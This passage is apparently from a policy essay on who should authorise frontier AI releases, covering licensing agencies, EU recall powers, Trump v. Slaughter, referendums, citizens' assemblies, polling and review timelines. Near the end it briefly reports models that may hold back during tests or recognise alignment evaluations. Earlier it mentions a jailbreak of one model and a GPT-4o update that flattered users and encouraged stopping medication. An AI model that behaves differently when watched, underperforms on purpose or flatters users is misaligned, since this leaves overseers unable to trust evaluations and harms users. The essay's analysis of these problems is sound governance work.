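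The framework also has no equivalent of the FAA's certificate, which a manufacturer needs before anyone flies in its aircraft. An agency would instead read reports from developers and outside evaluators. It could act if reports were missing, if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest or got too little time or access, or if the reports found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. It could seek fines, a ban on further releases until the developer fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use.

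To prevent overreach, Anthropic suggests that the agency might have to sue for any remedy, perhaps with temporary orders available for imminent catastrophes. It also suggests forbidding the agency to act on its own assessment of the risk. That ban would be a serious weakness. If a qualified evaluator with plenty of time cleared a model, and the agency's scientists then found that it could help a novice make a virus, the agency would have no grounds to act.

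Dario Amodei went further on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which proposes legislation on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, limits on how fast AI improves itself, and a slower pace for the whole industry. According to the passages quoted in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), a government agency or an organisation it licensed would have to test every frontier model. The government could block a commercial release, an internal deployment or even a training run that posed an unacceptable risk, and a defined administrative process would guard against "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Unlike OpenAI's blueprint, the proposal would cover the months in which only the developer's staff have a model. But it doesn't settle who should hold the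 power, because the wording would fit a cabinet secretary as well as an independent agency.

Under Sexton's plan for Third Way, a model that fails its review is not released to the public, whether the reviewer is CAISI or a licensed verifier. Because the review is compulsory, it gives the government a veto when CAISI carries it out, although Sexton denies wanting a standing government veto. The plan softens this by requiring any block to be temporary and, as far as possible, reversible, and by giving trusted defenders of critical infrastructure access first. Sexton would raise CAISI's budget to at least $100 million a year, but concedes that the White House could interfere with the agency, and that verifiers who depend on the laboratories for their fees might approve whatever they saw.

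### The European Commission's powers

The European Union has already given a public body the power to take a general-purpose model off the market. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall its model. The Commission's AI Office can first demand documents and test the model, and a panel of independent scientists can alert the office to a risk. The Commission can instead negotiate binding commitments with the company. A company that disobeys faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

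The Commission has had these enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 and does not appear to have ordered any model off the market. The Act does not require approval before release, so the Commission has to justify any intervention, though developers of the most capable models must assess the risks themselves and report serious incidents. The powers also cover open-weight models that pose a systemic risk, but a recall could stop only new downloads from the developer.

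An American lawyer would not call the European Commission an independent regulator. Its members serve five-year terms, and the EU treaties forbid them to take instructions from national governments. But the Commission is the EU's executive. It proposes laws, negotiates trade agreements and promotes European AI companies. The AI Office is one of its departments and has no board or fixed term of its own. The commissioners who rule on an American model may be discussing tariffs with the US government in the same week. The European Parliament can also force the whole Commission to resign by a two-thirds vote.

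Italy's data protection authority is fully independent, with four members whom parliament elects for seven-year terms. At the end of March 2023, it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and the company took ChatGPT offline in Italy. The authority published its reasons, including the lack of any check on users' ages, and then a list of the changes it wanted. ChatGPT returned four weeks later. An independent regulator can therefore move about as fast as the Commerce Department did in June 2026, and more openly. However, the Italian authority was applying a privacy law it knew well and did not have to judge whether the model could cause a catastrophe.

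### *Trump v. Slaughter*

The United States can no longer copy Italy's arrangement because of the Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026. The case concerned the Federal Trade Commission. By law, a president could remove its five members only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump fired the commission's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, saying their service did not fit his administration's priorities.

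The Court held, by six votes to three, that the president was entitled to do so. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, who cannot be responsible for officials without being able to dismiss them. The ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), which had upheld the same protection for the same commission. Congress had relied on that decision when it designed dozens of other agencies.

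A licensing agency for AI would almost certainly fall under the ruling. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court considers that an agency uses executive power whenever it carries out a mandate from Congress against private parties. Forbidding a developer to release a model is a clear example. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court let the governors of the Federal Reserve keep their removal protection because of the central bank's distinct history. The law firm Jones Day (2026) calls that protection narrow, and a new AI agency would have no such history.

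The Court did not decide whether Congress may protect "inferior officers", who work under the head of an agency, from dismissal. Congress might therefore give release decisions to a senior scientist at CAISI whom the director could dismiss only for misconduct. But this protection would achieve little if the director could overrule the scientist, and if nobody could, the scientist would probably not count as an inferior officer. The Court held in *United States v. Arthrex* (2021) that inferior officers cannot have the last word on executive decisions.

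Congress can still control how an agency acts. The Congressional Research Service mentions rules on quorums and the majority needed for a decision. Suppose an AI commission had five seats, with no more than three for the president's party, and needed four votes for any decision. Members of the president's party would need support from at least one member of the other party. A president could fire the other party's members, as Trump did at other agencies, but the commission could not act until the Senate had confirmed replacements.

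Whether this would deter a president depends on the default rule. If developers needed the commission's approval, firing its members would halt every release and infuriate the industry. But if developers could release a model unless the commission objected, firing its members would remove the only obstacle, and a president who wanted fewer restrictions would have good reason to do it.

Anthropic's idea is to make the agency sue to ban a model. A federal judge, who holds office for life and whom no president can dismiss, would then make the final decision. This protects developers better than it protects the public, because a president who wanted a dangerous model on the market could tell the agency not to sue, and courts very rarely force an agency to bring a case. Under licensing, the agency would have to issue an approval, which people with a sufficient stake could challenge in court.

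Published standards and court review can restrain politicians even when officials have no protection from dismissal. In December 2011 the FDA was ready to let girls of any age buy the emergency contraceptive Plan B One-Step without a prescription, but Kathleen Sebelius, the health secretary, overruled the agency. In April 2013 a federal judge found that her decision was politically motivated and had no scientific justification, and ordered the FDA to lift the restrictions. The judge could compare her decision with the FDA's evidence and usual practice because both were on record, though the correction took 16 months.

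## The case for direct public decision

Companies, ministers, legislators and regulators all claim to protect the people whom a dangerous release could harm, but none of them has to ask those people first. Senator Bernie Sanders objected in June 2026 to a few technology owners determining the future of AI "with no democratic input", as Cervantes (2026) reported in *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* The argument for letting the public decide directly has three premises:

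1. Deploying a frontier model imposes a serious risk on everyone, including people who never use it.
2. Nobody may impose a serious risk on other people without their consent.
3. Elected representatives cannot give that consent for the public, because voters have never given them a mandate on AI.

If all three premises are true, only the public itself can authorise a release.

### Whether every release is a serious risk

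Many releases endanger nobody outside the company's customers. A developer that makes an existing model cheaper or faster at translation does not need the world's consent. The claim that a release endangers the public is much more plausible for a model that can break into hospital networks or help someone design a virus, especially if the developer publishes the weights. Somebody would therefore have to decide which releases need public consent, and that would often be hard. In June, for example, Anthropic and the Commerce Department could not agree on whether Fable 5 added any danger beyond that of other public models.

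Delay also exposes people, without their consent, to flaws that a model could have found. For open weights, there is a good reason to treat the risks of delay and release differently, because the public can end a delay but cannot undo a release. That reason is weaker for a model that the developer can switch off.

### Consent and majority votes

Taken literally, the second premise would let any one person veto a release. It would also forbid much of ordinary life, since drivers endanger pedestrians and airlines fly over houses without asking anyone. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed a weaker rule in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), under which exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Pedestrians, for example, benefit from roads even though cars are dangerous. Under this rule, a developer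 would have to show that outsiders share in the benefits of its models, and anyone exposed to the danger without benefiting could still object.

A more practical version requires a majority vote instead of everyone's consent, so the people who lose the vote have not consented. They may have good reason to accept the result because everyone had an equal say, but that is also a reason to accept a law passed by an elected legislature. The case for a direct vote therefore depends heavily on the claim that legislators have no mandate.

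### Whether representatives have a mandate

There is some evidence that few members of Congress have a mandate from voters to decide about frontier models. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that AI came last among 13 issues that voters said they cared about in a September 2026 poll. In October, Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported that Americans had little confidence in either party to manage AI.

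But legislators regularly decide issues that nobody raised in the campaign. Hardly any British voters chose their member of Parliament in 2010 for their views on mitochondrial donation, yet Parliament still had the authority to permit it in 2015. If legislators needed a specific mandate for every serious risk, they could not respond to a war or a new disease until after the next election. Voters can also give legislators a mandate on AI by electing candidates who campaign on it, without deciding on any model's release themselves.

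The premise is more convincing as a criticism of the executive. The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic relied on a 2018 export statute, and neither the voters that year nor the members of Congress they elected were thinking about chatbots. But the obvious remedy is a new statute.

### Whose consent counts

Political theorists call the question of who should be allowed to vote the boundary problem. One common answer is that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have an equal part in making it. A model that finds flaws in widely used software affects almost anyone with a bank account or a medical record, so on this view a release in San Francisco would need a worldwide vote, which nobody could organise. Another answer is that only the people whom the resulting law binds should vote. That would exclude Canadians from a vote on an American release, though they face much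 the same risk as Americans. A vote can't settle who should be included either, because somebody would first have to decide who may take part in it.

An international body could give foreigners some influence through their governments. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, a University of Maryland survey of American voters, found support for working with other countries to set up an agency for large-scale AI projects. But such an agency would represent people even less directly than their own governments do, and the consent argument was meant to let people decide without representatives.

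People not yet born cannot vote, and open weights published this year could still be in use when they are adults. Today's voters can try to act on their behalf, but so can legislators. One sensible protection would be to require a larger majority for releases that future voters could not undo.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published the best-known demand for public consent, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, on 22 October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there was a broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple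 co-founder Steve Wozniak, former Trump strategist Steve Bannon and more than 100,000 other people.

Under the statement, a system needs both scientists' agreement that it is safe and public support, so either group could block it alone. If nobody acts, development stays banned. The statement is stricter than a rule about deployment, because the public would have to approve a system before anyone built it.

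The statement does not specify how to tell when buy-in exists. Fifty-five per cent in an opinion poll would hardly be "strong", while two-thirds in a referendum probably would be, but the statement sets no threshold, procedure or electorate. This vagueness is useful in a petition because people who disagree about the details can still sign it. In a law it would be a serious gap, because whoever certified that the public had bought in would have the final authority.

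The institute published a poll of 2,000 American adults around the same time. Sixty-four per cent said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5 per cent favoured fast development with little regulation. The poll is decent evidence that superhuman AI had no public buy-in in 2025. It is less clear whether a favourable poll could ever count as consent, because people answer in seconds and bear no responsibility for the outcome.

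### Referendums, assemblies and consultations

The three main formal ways to ask the public are referendums, citizens' assemblies and consultations. Every adult citizen may vote in a referendum, but most voters learn about the issue only from the campaigns and the news. Whether the result binds the government depends on the constitution. A citizens' assembly usually has between 50 and 150 members, who spend several weekends questioning experts and each other. They learn far more than referendum voters do, but their advice seldom binds the government. In a consultation, a government or company invites comments but makes the decision itself. Most respondents are self-selected, so they tend to have strong views or something to gain.

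Ireland has combined a citizens' assembly with a referendum. A chair and 99 citizens began hearing evidence on abortion in November 2016 and recommended liberalising the law. A parliamentary committee then examined their proposals, and in May 2018 about 66 per cent of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban. The process gave voters a considered proposal and a binding vote, but it took 18 months, and developers released several generations of frontier models in the 18 months before December 2026.

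The United States has no national referendum, and a binding one would need a constitutional amendment. About half the states let voters pass laws directly, including California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters. Unless Congress overrode the state's law, Californians could therefore vote on conditions for releasing models used worldwide, although they are a tiny fraction of the people at risk.

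### Zwentendorf

In 1978 Austria held a referendum on whether to switch on its first nuclear power station, a finished plant at Zwentendorf on the Danube. Parliament passed a law in July to allow it to operate, but Chancellor Bruno Kreisky, who supported the plant, agreed to put the law to a binding vote. On 5 November, 50.5 per cent of voters rejected the law, on a turnout of 64 per cent. The margin was about 30,000 votes out of 3.2 million.

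Parliament accepted the result and in December banned nuclear fission for power. Zwentendorf never produced any electricity. The government and the industry had spent billions of schillings on the plant, but they gave it up because slightly more than half of the voters opposed it. A referendum can evidently stop a deployment even after the money has been spent, when a developer or a minister would find it hardest to stop.

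It is less clear what the voters were deciding. Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, which gave his opponents a reason to vote no whatever they thought of reactors. He stayed in office, and his party increased its majority six months later. The yes-or-no question also ruled out a middle course, such as a trial period or stricter safety conditions. The utilities then built a coal-fired power station nearby to replace the lost capacity, although voters had not been asked to compare the dangers of coal with those of nuclear power.

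The vote also illustrates the boundary problem. An accident at Zwentendorf could have contaminated the river upstream of Bratislava and Budapest, but Czechoslovaks and Hungarians had no vote. Austrians later had no vote on the Czech Republic's Temelín nuclear plant, near their border. After it started in 2000, more than 900,000 Austrians signed a petition against it, but the plant kept running.

### The Cambridge review board

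In 1976, Harvard University planned a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for moderately hazardous experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. Some scientists feared that altered bacteria could escape and cause disease. In July the city council asked for a three-month pause on the riskier work and later extended it. The city manager appointed eight residents, none of whom worked on recombinant DNA, to a review board. They included a nurse, a doctor, a structural engineer and a former mayor who sold heating oil.

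The Cambridge Experimentation Review Board spent about 100 hours over four months on testimony and discussion. Its members visited laboratories, questioned scientists on both sides and staged a mock trial where the two sides could cross-examine each other. In January 1977 they unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under federal guidelines, with extra precautions such as training for laboratory staff, tests on the bacteria and a community representative on each institution's safety committee. The council adopted most of these recommendations in February and banned the most dangerous class of experiments.

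The board asked what precautions would make the remaining uncertainty tolerable to the neighbours, a question that laypeople turned out to be able to answer. It did not try to settle the biology, and the result was more useful than a yes or no would have been. The city had stopped the disputed work while the board learned about the risk, so nobody had to live with that risk in the meantime.

Still, this was not quite a direct public decision, because an official chose the board's members, the board could only advise, and elected councillors made the law. Neighbouring Somerville and Boston had no seats, though bacteria could have spread there too. The experiments the board studied also changed little between August and January, an advantage that a board for AI would lack.

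### Consultations run by developers

AI companies have tried consulting the public. In 2023 OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to design ways for the public to influence its models. Moats and Ganguly (2024), in *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?*, interviewed some of the teams and found that they shared several unspoken assumptions, including that participation must be large-scale, concern a single model and produce abstract principles that people agree on. Moats and Ganguly suggest other forms of participation, perhaps not run by technology companies. People who think a model should not exist can contribute little to a list of principles for how it should behave.

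The same year, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results, and later added one of the ideas, respect for disability rights, to the rules for Claude 3. Anthropic decided how much influence the participants had.

Abiri (2026) argues in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that written rules, appeals and outside boards can make a company's decisions less arbitrary but cannot justify its power to make them, because that power does not come from any political community. On this view, a developer could run an excellent consultation before each release and still lack the public's authorisation.

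A less ambitious form of public input begins after release. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and users complained that it flattered them, endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI had not identified the problem in advance and withdrew the update about a week later. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) propose collecting such complaints systematically. People would report problems with a particular system, and a company, a customer or an outside body would combine the reports and act on any pattern. The United States already collects reports of vaccine side effects this way.

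This is fast, cheap and open to anyone affected, but it works only if somebody can still withdraw the model. It also works best for harms that people can trace to a product, and many cyberattacks can't be traced that way.

### What people think after hearing the arguments

In the summer of 2025, the Program for Public Consultation surveyed 1,202 adults for *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025). It gave them a briefing and the best arguments for and against several proposals. Experts from each side had checked the material. Seventy-nine per cent then said that AI programs should have to pass a government-run test before deployment if they would make decisions with a major impact on people's lives, such as those about healthcare or loans. Support was slightly higher among Republicans (84 per cent) than among Democrats (81 per cent).

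The survey found strong support for licensing, even after respondents were given the counterarguments. But it asked about programs that decide on mortgages and medical treatment, and people might answer differently about a general-purpose model. It also compared the proposals to the testing of new drugs, which may have made them sound familiar and reasonable. It did not record respondents' views before the briefing, so it measures informed opinion but not whether the briefing changed anyone's mind.

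The same programme asked about a treaty banning weapons that use AI to fire without human control. The University of Maryland, which houses the programme, reports that between 74 and 81 per cent found the arguments for a treaty convincing. Fewer found the arguments against it convincing. In the end 74 per cent supported the treaty, down from 81 per cent in 2024. The two surveys used separate samples, so the fall may reflect a year of news about AI more than any effect of deliberation.

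Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab measures how opinions change by surveying people before and after they talk in small groups and question experts. It ran such a forum for Meta in October 2023 with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, whose views of AI became somewhat more favourable. A second forum, a year later, included 887 people from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. Its participants supported AI agents that remember earlier conversations, as long as users are told and stay in control.

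These experiments show that ordinary people can discuss AI sensibly and accept it on conditions, much as the Cambridge board did. But the experiments are weak evidence about deployment, because Meta's forums dealt with how chatbots and agents should behave. Nobody asked the participants whether Meta should release a model, and Meta had no obligation to follow their advice.

### Whom the public wants in charge

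The consent argument assumes that people want to make these decisions, and the September poll that Gold reported gives this only limited support. Among the 1,502 registered voters surveyed, Democrats and Republicans agreed that the American public, not billionaires in Silicon Valley, should decide the future of AI development. But hardly anyone prefers billionaires to the public, and the result does not show whether voters want to decide by referendum or by electing a Congress. The poll's sponsor was also a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a New York politician whose failed run for Congress the AI industry had opposed.

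When pollsters name institutions, people mostly choose experts and agencies. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in October that 48 per cent put independent experts from outside government and the industry among the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI. A third chose a new federal agency like the Food and Drug Administration. AI companies and an international organisation got 21 per cent each, and 17 per cent trusted nobody on the list. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reported that 74 per cent of voters in a poll for Harvard's Center for American Political Studies wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI.

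The figures of 33 and 74 per cent for an agency come from different questions, so they do not show that the two groups of respondents disagreed. Navigator's respondents had to rank an agency against other bodies, while the Harvard figure measures support for an agency that the question described as bipartisan. A person could easily support the agency in the Harvard poll and leave it out of their top three in Navigator's.

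Leaving experts off the list changes the results more. In a Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters in December 2025, the technology industry came first with 28 per cent, ahead of state governments with 26, Congress with 24 and the president with 11, as Balara (2025) reported in *Voters say go slow on AI development*. Yet the *AI Polling Memo* (2026), a list of surveys from the campaign group Public Citizen, includes one in which Americans rejected industry self-regulation by six to one. Both results could be right, because people who distrust technology companies may distrust politicians even more.

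Other poll questions include reasons for choosing an answer. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, offered voters the option that Congress should lead on AI "because it represents the public interest" and would not follow companies' profit motives. Its *Nationwide Survey* (2023) found that 41 per cent chose this option, not far below the experts' score in Navigator's poll. Voters were much less enthusiastic about Congress in the Fox poll, which named it without giving a reason.

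In spring 2025, RAND, a research organisation, asked 2,000 adults whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. The most common answer was "none of the above", according to *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026). More than half of those who picked an arrangement chose either a multinational partnership or a partnership between government and business. Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as having no opinion, but it could also express distrust of everyone on the list. The question covered running the systems as well as overseeing them.

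In surveys, most Americans consistently say they want someone outside the companies to check powerful AI. Which body they prefer depends a good deal on the options offered, and there is little sign that they want to judge individual models themselves. This counts against the consent argument, because if people would rather have independent experts decide, a referendum on every release would override that preference.

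Whoever wrote a referendum question would have a large influence on the result. In a Politico poll that Goddard (2026) quoted in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, 63 per cent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind other countries. A ballot question on requiring permission for dangerous models could therefore pass easily, but fail if it mentioned China.

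### Himmelreich's objection

In *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues against involving more people in more decisions about AI, and gives five reasons. Broader participation does not answer any real demand for legitimacy, and it duplicates existing institutions. It uses a lot of resources, which leads to injustices. It is morally short-sighted, so the public overlooks some problems and creates others. It is also the wrong response to the injustices that motivate calls for it. Himmelreich would instead make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic.

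Some of these reasons apply less to frontier models than to AI in general. A shop that uses AI to predict demand for umbrellas does not need public authorisation, but a company that exposes millions of strangers to serious danger plausibly does. The point about duplication also holds only if existing institutions work, and the June order against Anthropic gives some reason to doubt that they do.

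The concern about resources is more serious. The Cambridge board needed about 100 hours from each member for one technology in one city, and people with two jobs or small children can rarely spare that. *The urban right to AI* (2026), a paper on AI in public spaces, replies that cities already pay for consultation on physical infrastructure, could scale the effort to the risk, and should also weigh the consequences of harmful or illegitimate deployments. On expertise, it argues that residents need to set only the objectives, the constraints and the acceptable risk, not the technical parameters. It has a weaker answer to the danger that organised interests will take over, which is to train the participants and write clear rules.

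Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, consider eight sceptical arguments plausible at first sight but mistaken. They accept that democratisation may have drawbacks and that people still disagree about what the word means. That disagreement matters for open weights, which developers often describe as democratic because anyone can use them. According to an essay in New Global Politics, democracy is about making collective decisions fairly, which takes more than access. A developer that publishes its weights gives everyone access to the model but leaves others no say in whether to release it.

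Supporters of participation have conceded part of Himmelreich's case. *Power to the People?* (2022), a study of participatory AI, accepts that democratic institutions and laws could settle some decisions better than participation could. How much risk to accept from a frontier model looks like one of those decisions. Himmelreich's alternative would also help with the consent problem, and be much less burdensome than participation, if it required the White House to publish its review framework, hear objections and give reasons for each order.

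His argument is weakest for a rare, irreversible decision, such as whether developers may ever publish the weights of models that could help a novice make a virus. The resources matter less when the public decides once for a whole class of models, and a year's delay is tolerable if the weights stay private in the meantime. A citizens' assembly could draft the conditions, and the legislature could be required to vote on them. The public would not have the final authority, but legislators who rejected its considered advice would have to do so on the record.

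## Who can judge a model well enough and soon enough

Whoever has final authority over a release has to decide before the model is out of date and know enough about it to decide well. Developers, ministers and agencies can usually act in time, but legislatures and voters usually can't, at least for individual models. Developers know the most about their models, but even they are left uncertain after testing, and no test can show how much risk the public ought to accept.

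### How long decisions take

The clearest evidence of how long an official review took in 2026 comes from GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced a limited preview on 26 June. Twelve days later, Stan (2026), in *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*, reported that the Commerce Department had cleared a wide release. Until then only about 20 partners could use the model, and the government had approved each one. The full process took longer than 12 days, because officials had asked for the restriction before the preview began and OpenAI had already spent several weeks looking for weaknesses in its safeguards.

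The June executive order allows up to 30 days for a government review, but its published text sets no minimum and does not require officials to reach a conclusion in that time. The 30-day limit looks like a compromise. The May draft allowed 90 days and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a note by the lobbying firm BGR.

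None of these figures seems to rest on published evidence. A reviewer could supply some by recording how many days after getting access it found each serious flaw. A 90-day review would be too long if testers found nearly all of them within two weeks, and 30 days would be too short if serious flaws kept turning up in the third month. The jailbreak behind the June order against Anthropic became known within three days of Fable 5's release. That is only one case, but it suggests adding testers may help more than giving the same testers more time.

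Ordinary legislation is far slower. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. ChatGPT appeared 19 months later, while legislators were still debating the text, and they had to add rules for general-purpose models. Those rules applied from August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them only a year later.

Legislatures can move much faster in an emergency. In March 1933, during a run on American banks, Congress passed a banking bill the day it was introduced, although most House members had not seen a copy. The British Parliament took six days to pass the Coronavirus Act 2020, which ran to more than 300 pages. New Zealand banned most semi-automatic weapons 26 days after a gunman murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch.

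| Decision | Time | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| US Emergency Banking Act, 1933 | Same day | All banks |
| US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | 3 days after release | Two models |
| UK Coronavirus Act, 2020 | 6 days | Emergency powers |
| Clearance of GPT-5.6, 2026 | 12 days after preview | One model family |
| US bank rescue, 2008 | 13 days | Up to $700 billion of support |
| New Zealand gun ban, 2019 | 26 days after the attack | A class of weapons |
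| US voluntary review, 2026 | Up to 30 days | One model at a time |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | 4 years 3 months from proposal to application | A class of models |

The speed of the emergency laws is weaker evidence for legislative control of releases than it seems. Legislators passed each law after a disaster had begun, so they did not need to be persuaded that the danger was real. Even then, the House rejected the first version of the 2008 bank rescue and passed another only after the stock market had fallen sharply. Legislators would have to decide to hold back a model before any disaster, when they can reasonably disagree about whether the danger is real.

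These laws also left individual cases to other bodies. In 1933 the Treasury, not Congress, decided which banks could reopen, using powers the new law confirmed. New Zealand's Parliament described the weapons it was banning and left the police to collect them. An emergency law on AI would probably do the same by giving a minister power over a kind of model.

### A release calendar

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and OpenAI began its preview of GPT-5.6 on 26 June, 17 days later. GPT-6 Astra followed about ten weeks later, in early September, and Fable 5.2 about nine weeks after that, by 11 November. The actual gaps between releases were shorter, because this list omits Fable 5.1, Anthropic's Opus models and all models from Google and Chinese developers.

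Suppose each developer had handed its model to a reviewer on those dates and waited for a decision, and the reviewer had one team that examined one model at a time.

- With 12-day reviews, the team would finish Fable 5 on 21 June and GPT-5.6 on 8 July. No model would have to wait for another.
- With 30-day reviews, Fable 5 would occupy the team until 9 July. GPT-5.6 would wait 13 days for its review to start and get a decision on 8 August. A second team would remove the wait.
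- With ten-month reviews, the FDA's target for most new drugs, Fable 5 would get a decision in April 2027 and Fable 5.2 in October 2029. Hiring more teams would end the queue but would not shorten the ten months.
- With an emergency statute for each model, passed as fast as New Zealand's gun law, Congress could decide on Fable 5 by 5 July and GPT-5.6 by 31 July. It would need four such statutes in about five months, in a year when members also wanted to go home and campaign.
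- With a referendum every four months, roughly the time between Austria's law on the Zwentendorf reactor and the vote on it, voters would reach Fable 5 in October 2026 and Fable 5.2 in October 2027.

A developer, a government department or a well-staffed regulator could therefore rule on every model. A legislature or the public could realistically rule only on classes of models, except in rare cases where the decision can wait, and each class would have to stay relevant after the models that prompted the vote had been replaced. A statute that named GPT-5.6 would have been useless within months, but one about models that can break into well-defended networks could still apply years later.

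Starting earlier would also make a review less disruptive. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it, so a 30-day review that began with internal use would have ended 12 days before the announcement. The developer might change the model in the meantime, so the reviewer would have to check the final version too. Safety is another reason to start early. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warned in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge during development. Amodei has proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model is used to help build the next one, which would leave time for a review at that stage.

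### Dahl on guardianship

Even if an agency can decide in 12 days, perhaps it should not decide alone. The political scientist Robert Dahl considered a similar problem in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons: Democracy versus Guardianship* (1985). A president and a few advisers could start a war that would kill hundreds of millions of people, and voters had little influence over the strategy. Dahl called rule by a specially qualified minority "guardianship", after the guardians in Plato's *Republic*, and argued that Americans had in effect accepted it for nuclear weapons.

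Guardianship makes sense only if the guardians are better qualified to govern than everyone else. Dahl argued that governing well takes moral understanding as well as technical knowledge, and that training in physics or military strategy does not supply it. Many of the strategists' judgements were not purely technical. Nobody had fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so forecasts depended on untested assumptions about how leaders would behave. Choosing between a likely small loss and an unlikely enormous one also depends on a person's attitude to risk, which expertise cannot correct.

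Dahl thought the public could let experts make decisions such as where to aim missiles, as long as the public could judge the results and take the power back. He complained that citizens had lost that control.

A model might, for example, help doctors choose cancer treatments but also be good at breaking into computer networks. Suppose that releasing it now, instead of in three months when more companies have fixed their software, would save 2,000 patients. Early release might also help criminals attack hospitals and power grids, which would kill 50,000 people. If it adds a 4 per cent chance of such an attack, the expected deaths equal the lives saved.

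Suppose testers' estimates of that chance range from 1 to 10 per cent. This disagreement is technical, and better tests or a survey of unrepaired hospital systems could narrow it. If the testers eventually agreed on a low enough or high enough figure, they would in effect settle whether to release the model. At 0.1 per cent, the expected deaths would be 50 and almost everyone would favour release, while at 30 per cent they would be 15,000 and almost everyone would oppose it.

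Suppose experts agreed that releasing a model would save 2,000 patients through better treatment, but carried a 3 per cent chance of an attack that would kill 50,000 people. The expected deaths from an attack would be 1,500, so a person who wanted to minimise deaths would release the model. Another person might refuse because losing 50,000 people at once could do lasting damage to a country, or because they think it is worse to expose strangers to an attack than to make patients wait for a better treatment. Neither has made a technical mistake. A security engineer can explain where the 3 per cent comes from, but that expertise gives them no special authority to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

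Dahl's argument is therefore strongest in the middle of the range, where the hard cases are. Legislators have an advantage over engineers there because the people who bear the risk can vote them out. The argument doesn't show that legislators are wiser about right and wrong. They also still need to listen to experts, since a legislature that mistook a 3 per cent risk for 0.03 per cent would be weighing the wrong risk.

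Asking each side what it would do if the chance of an attack were 1, 3 or 10 per cent shows whether they disagree about the facts or about how to respond to them. If their answers match, the dispute is about the facts, and more testing could settle it. Otherwise more testing won't help, and somebody with a mandate has to choose.

A legislature could decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and leave the regulator to estimate each model's risk. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, suggests a similar division for governance work done by AI systems. These systems could do much of the research for a risk threshold, but an accountable human might still have to accept or reject the threshold.

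### What tests can show

Testers often can't quantify the danger, although the example assumed they could. Tests are better at proving that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. If a model writes a working attack on a web browser, it plainly has that ability. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability, or the testers may have prompted it poorly, run out of time or not noticed that it was holding back.

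Gillian Hadfield admits in the Washington Examiner that testers still cannot say when they have tested a model enough to call it safe. Khan points out that there are no agreed methods for measuring loss of control, AI's ability to improve itself, or even cyber and biological capabilities. A licensing body that demanded proof of safety would therefore never approve anything. The law would have to define what evidence is enough. It could, for example, require that skilled testers with full access had failed to produce a working attack in a fixed number of hours.

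Testing how a model will choose to behave is harder still, because the model may recognise the test. When AISI examined a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, the model considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. The figure appears in 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

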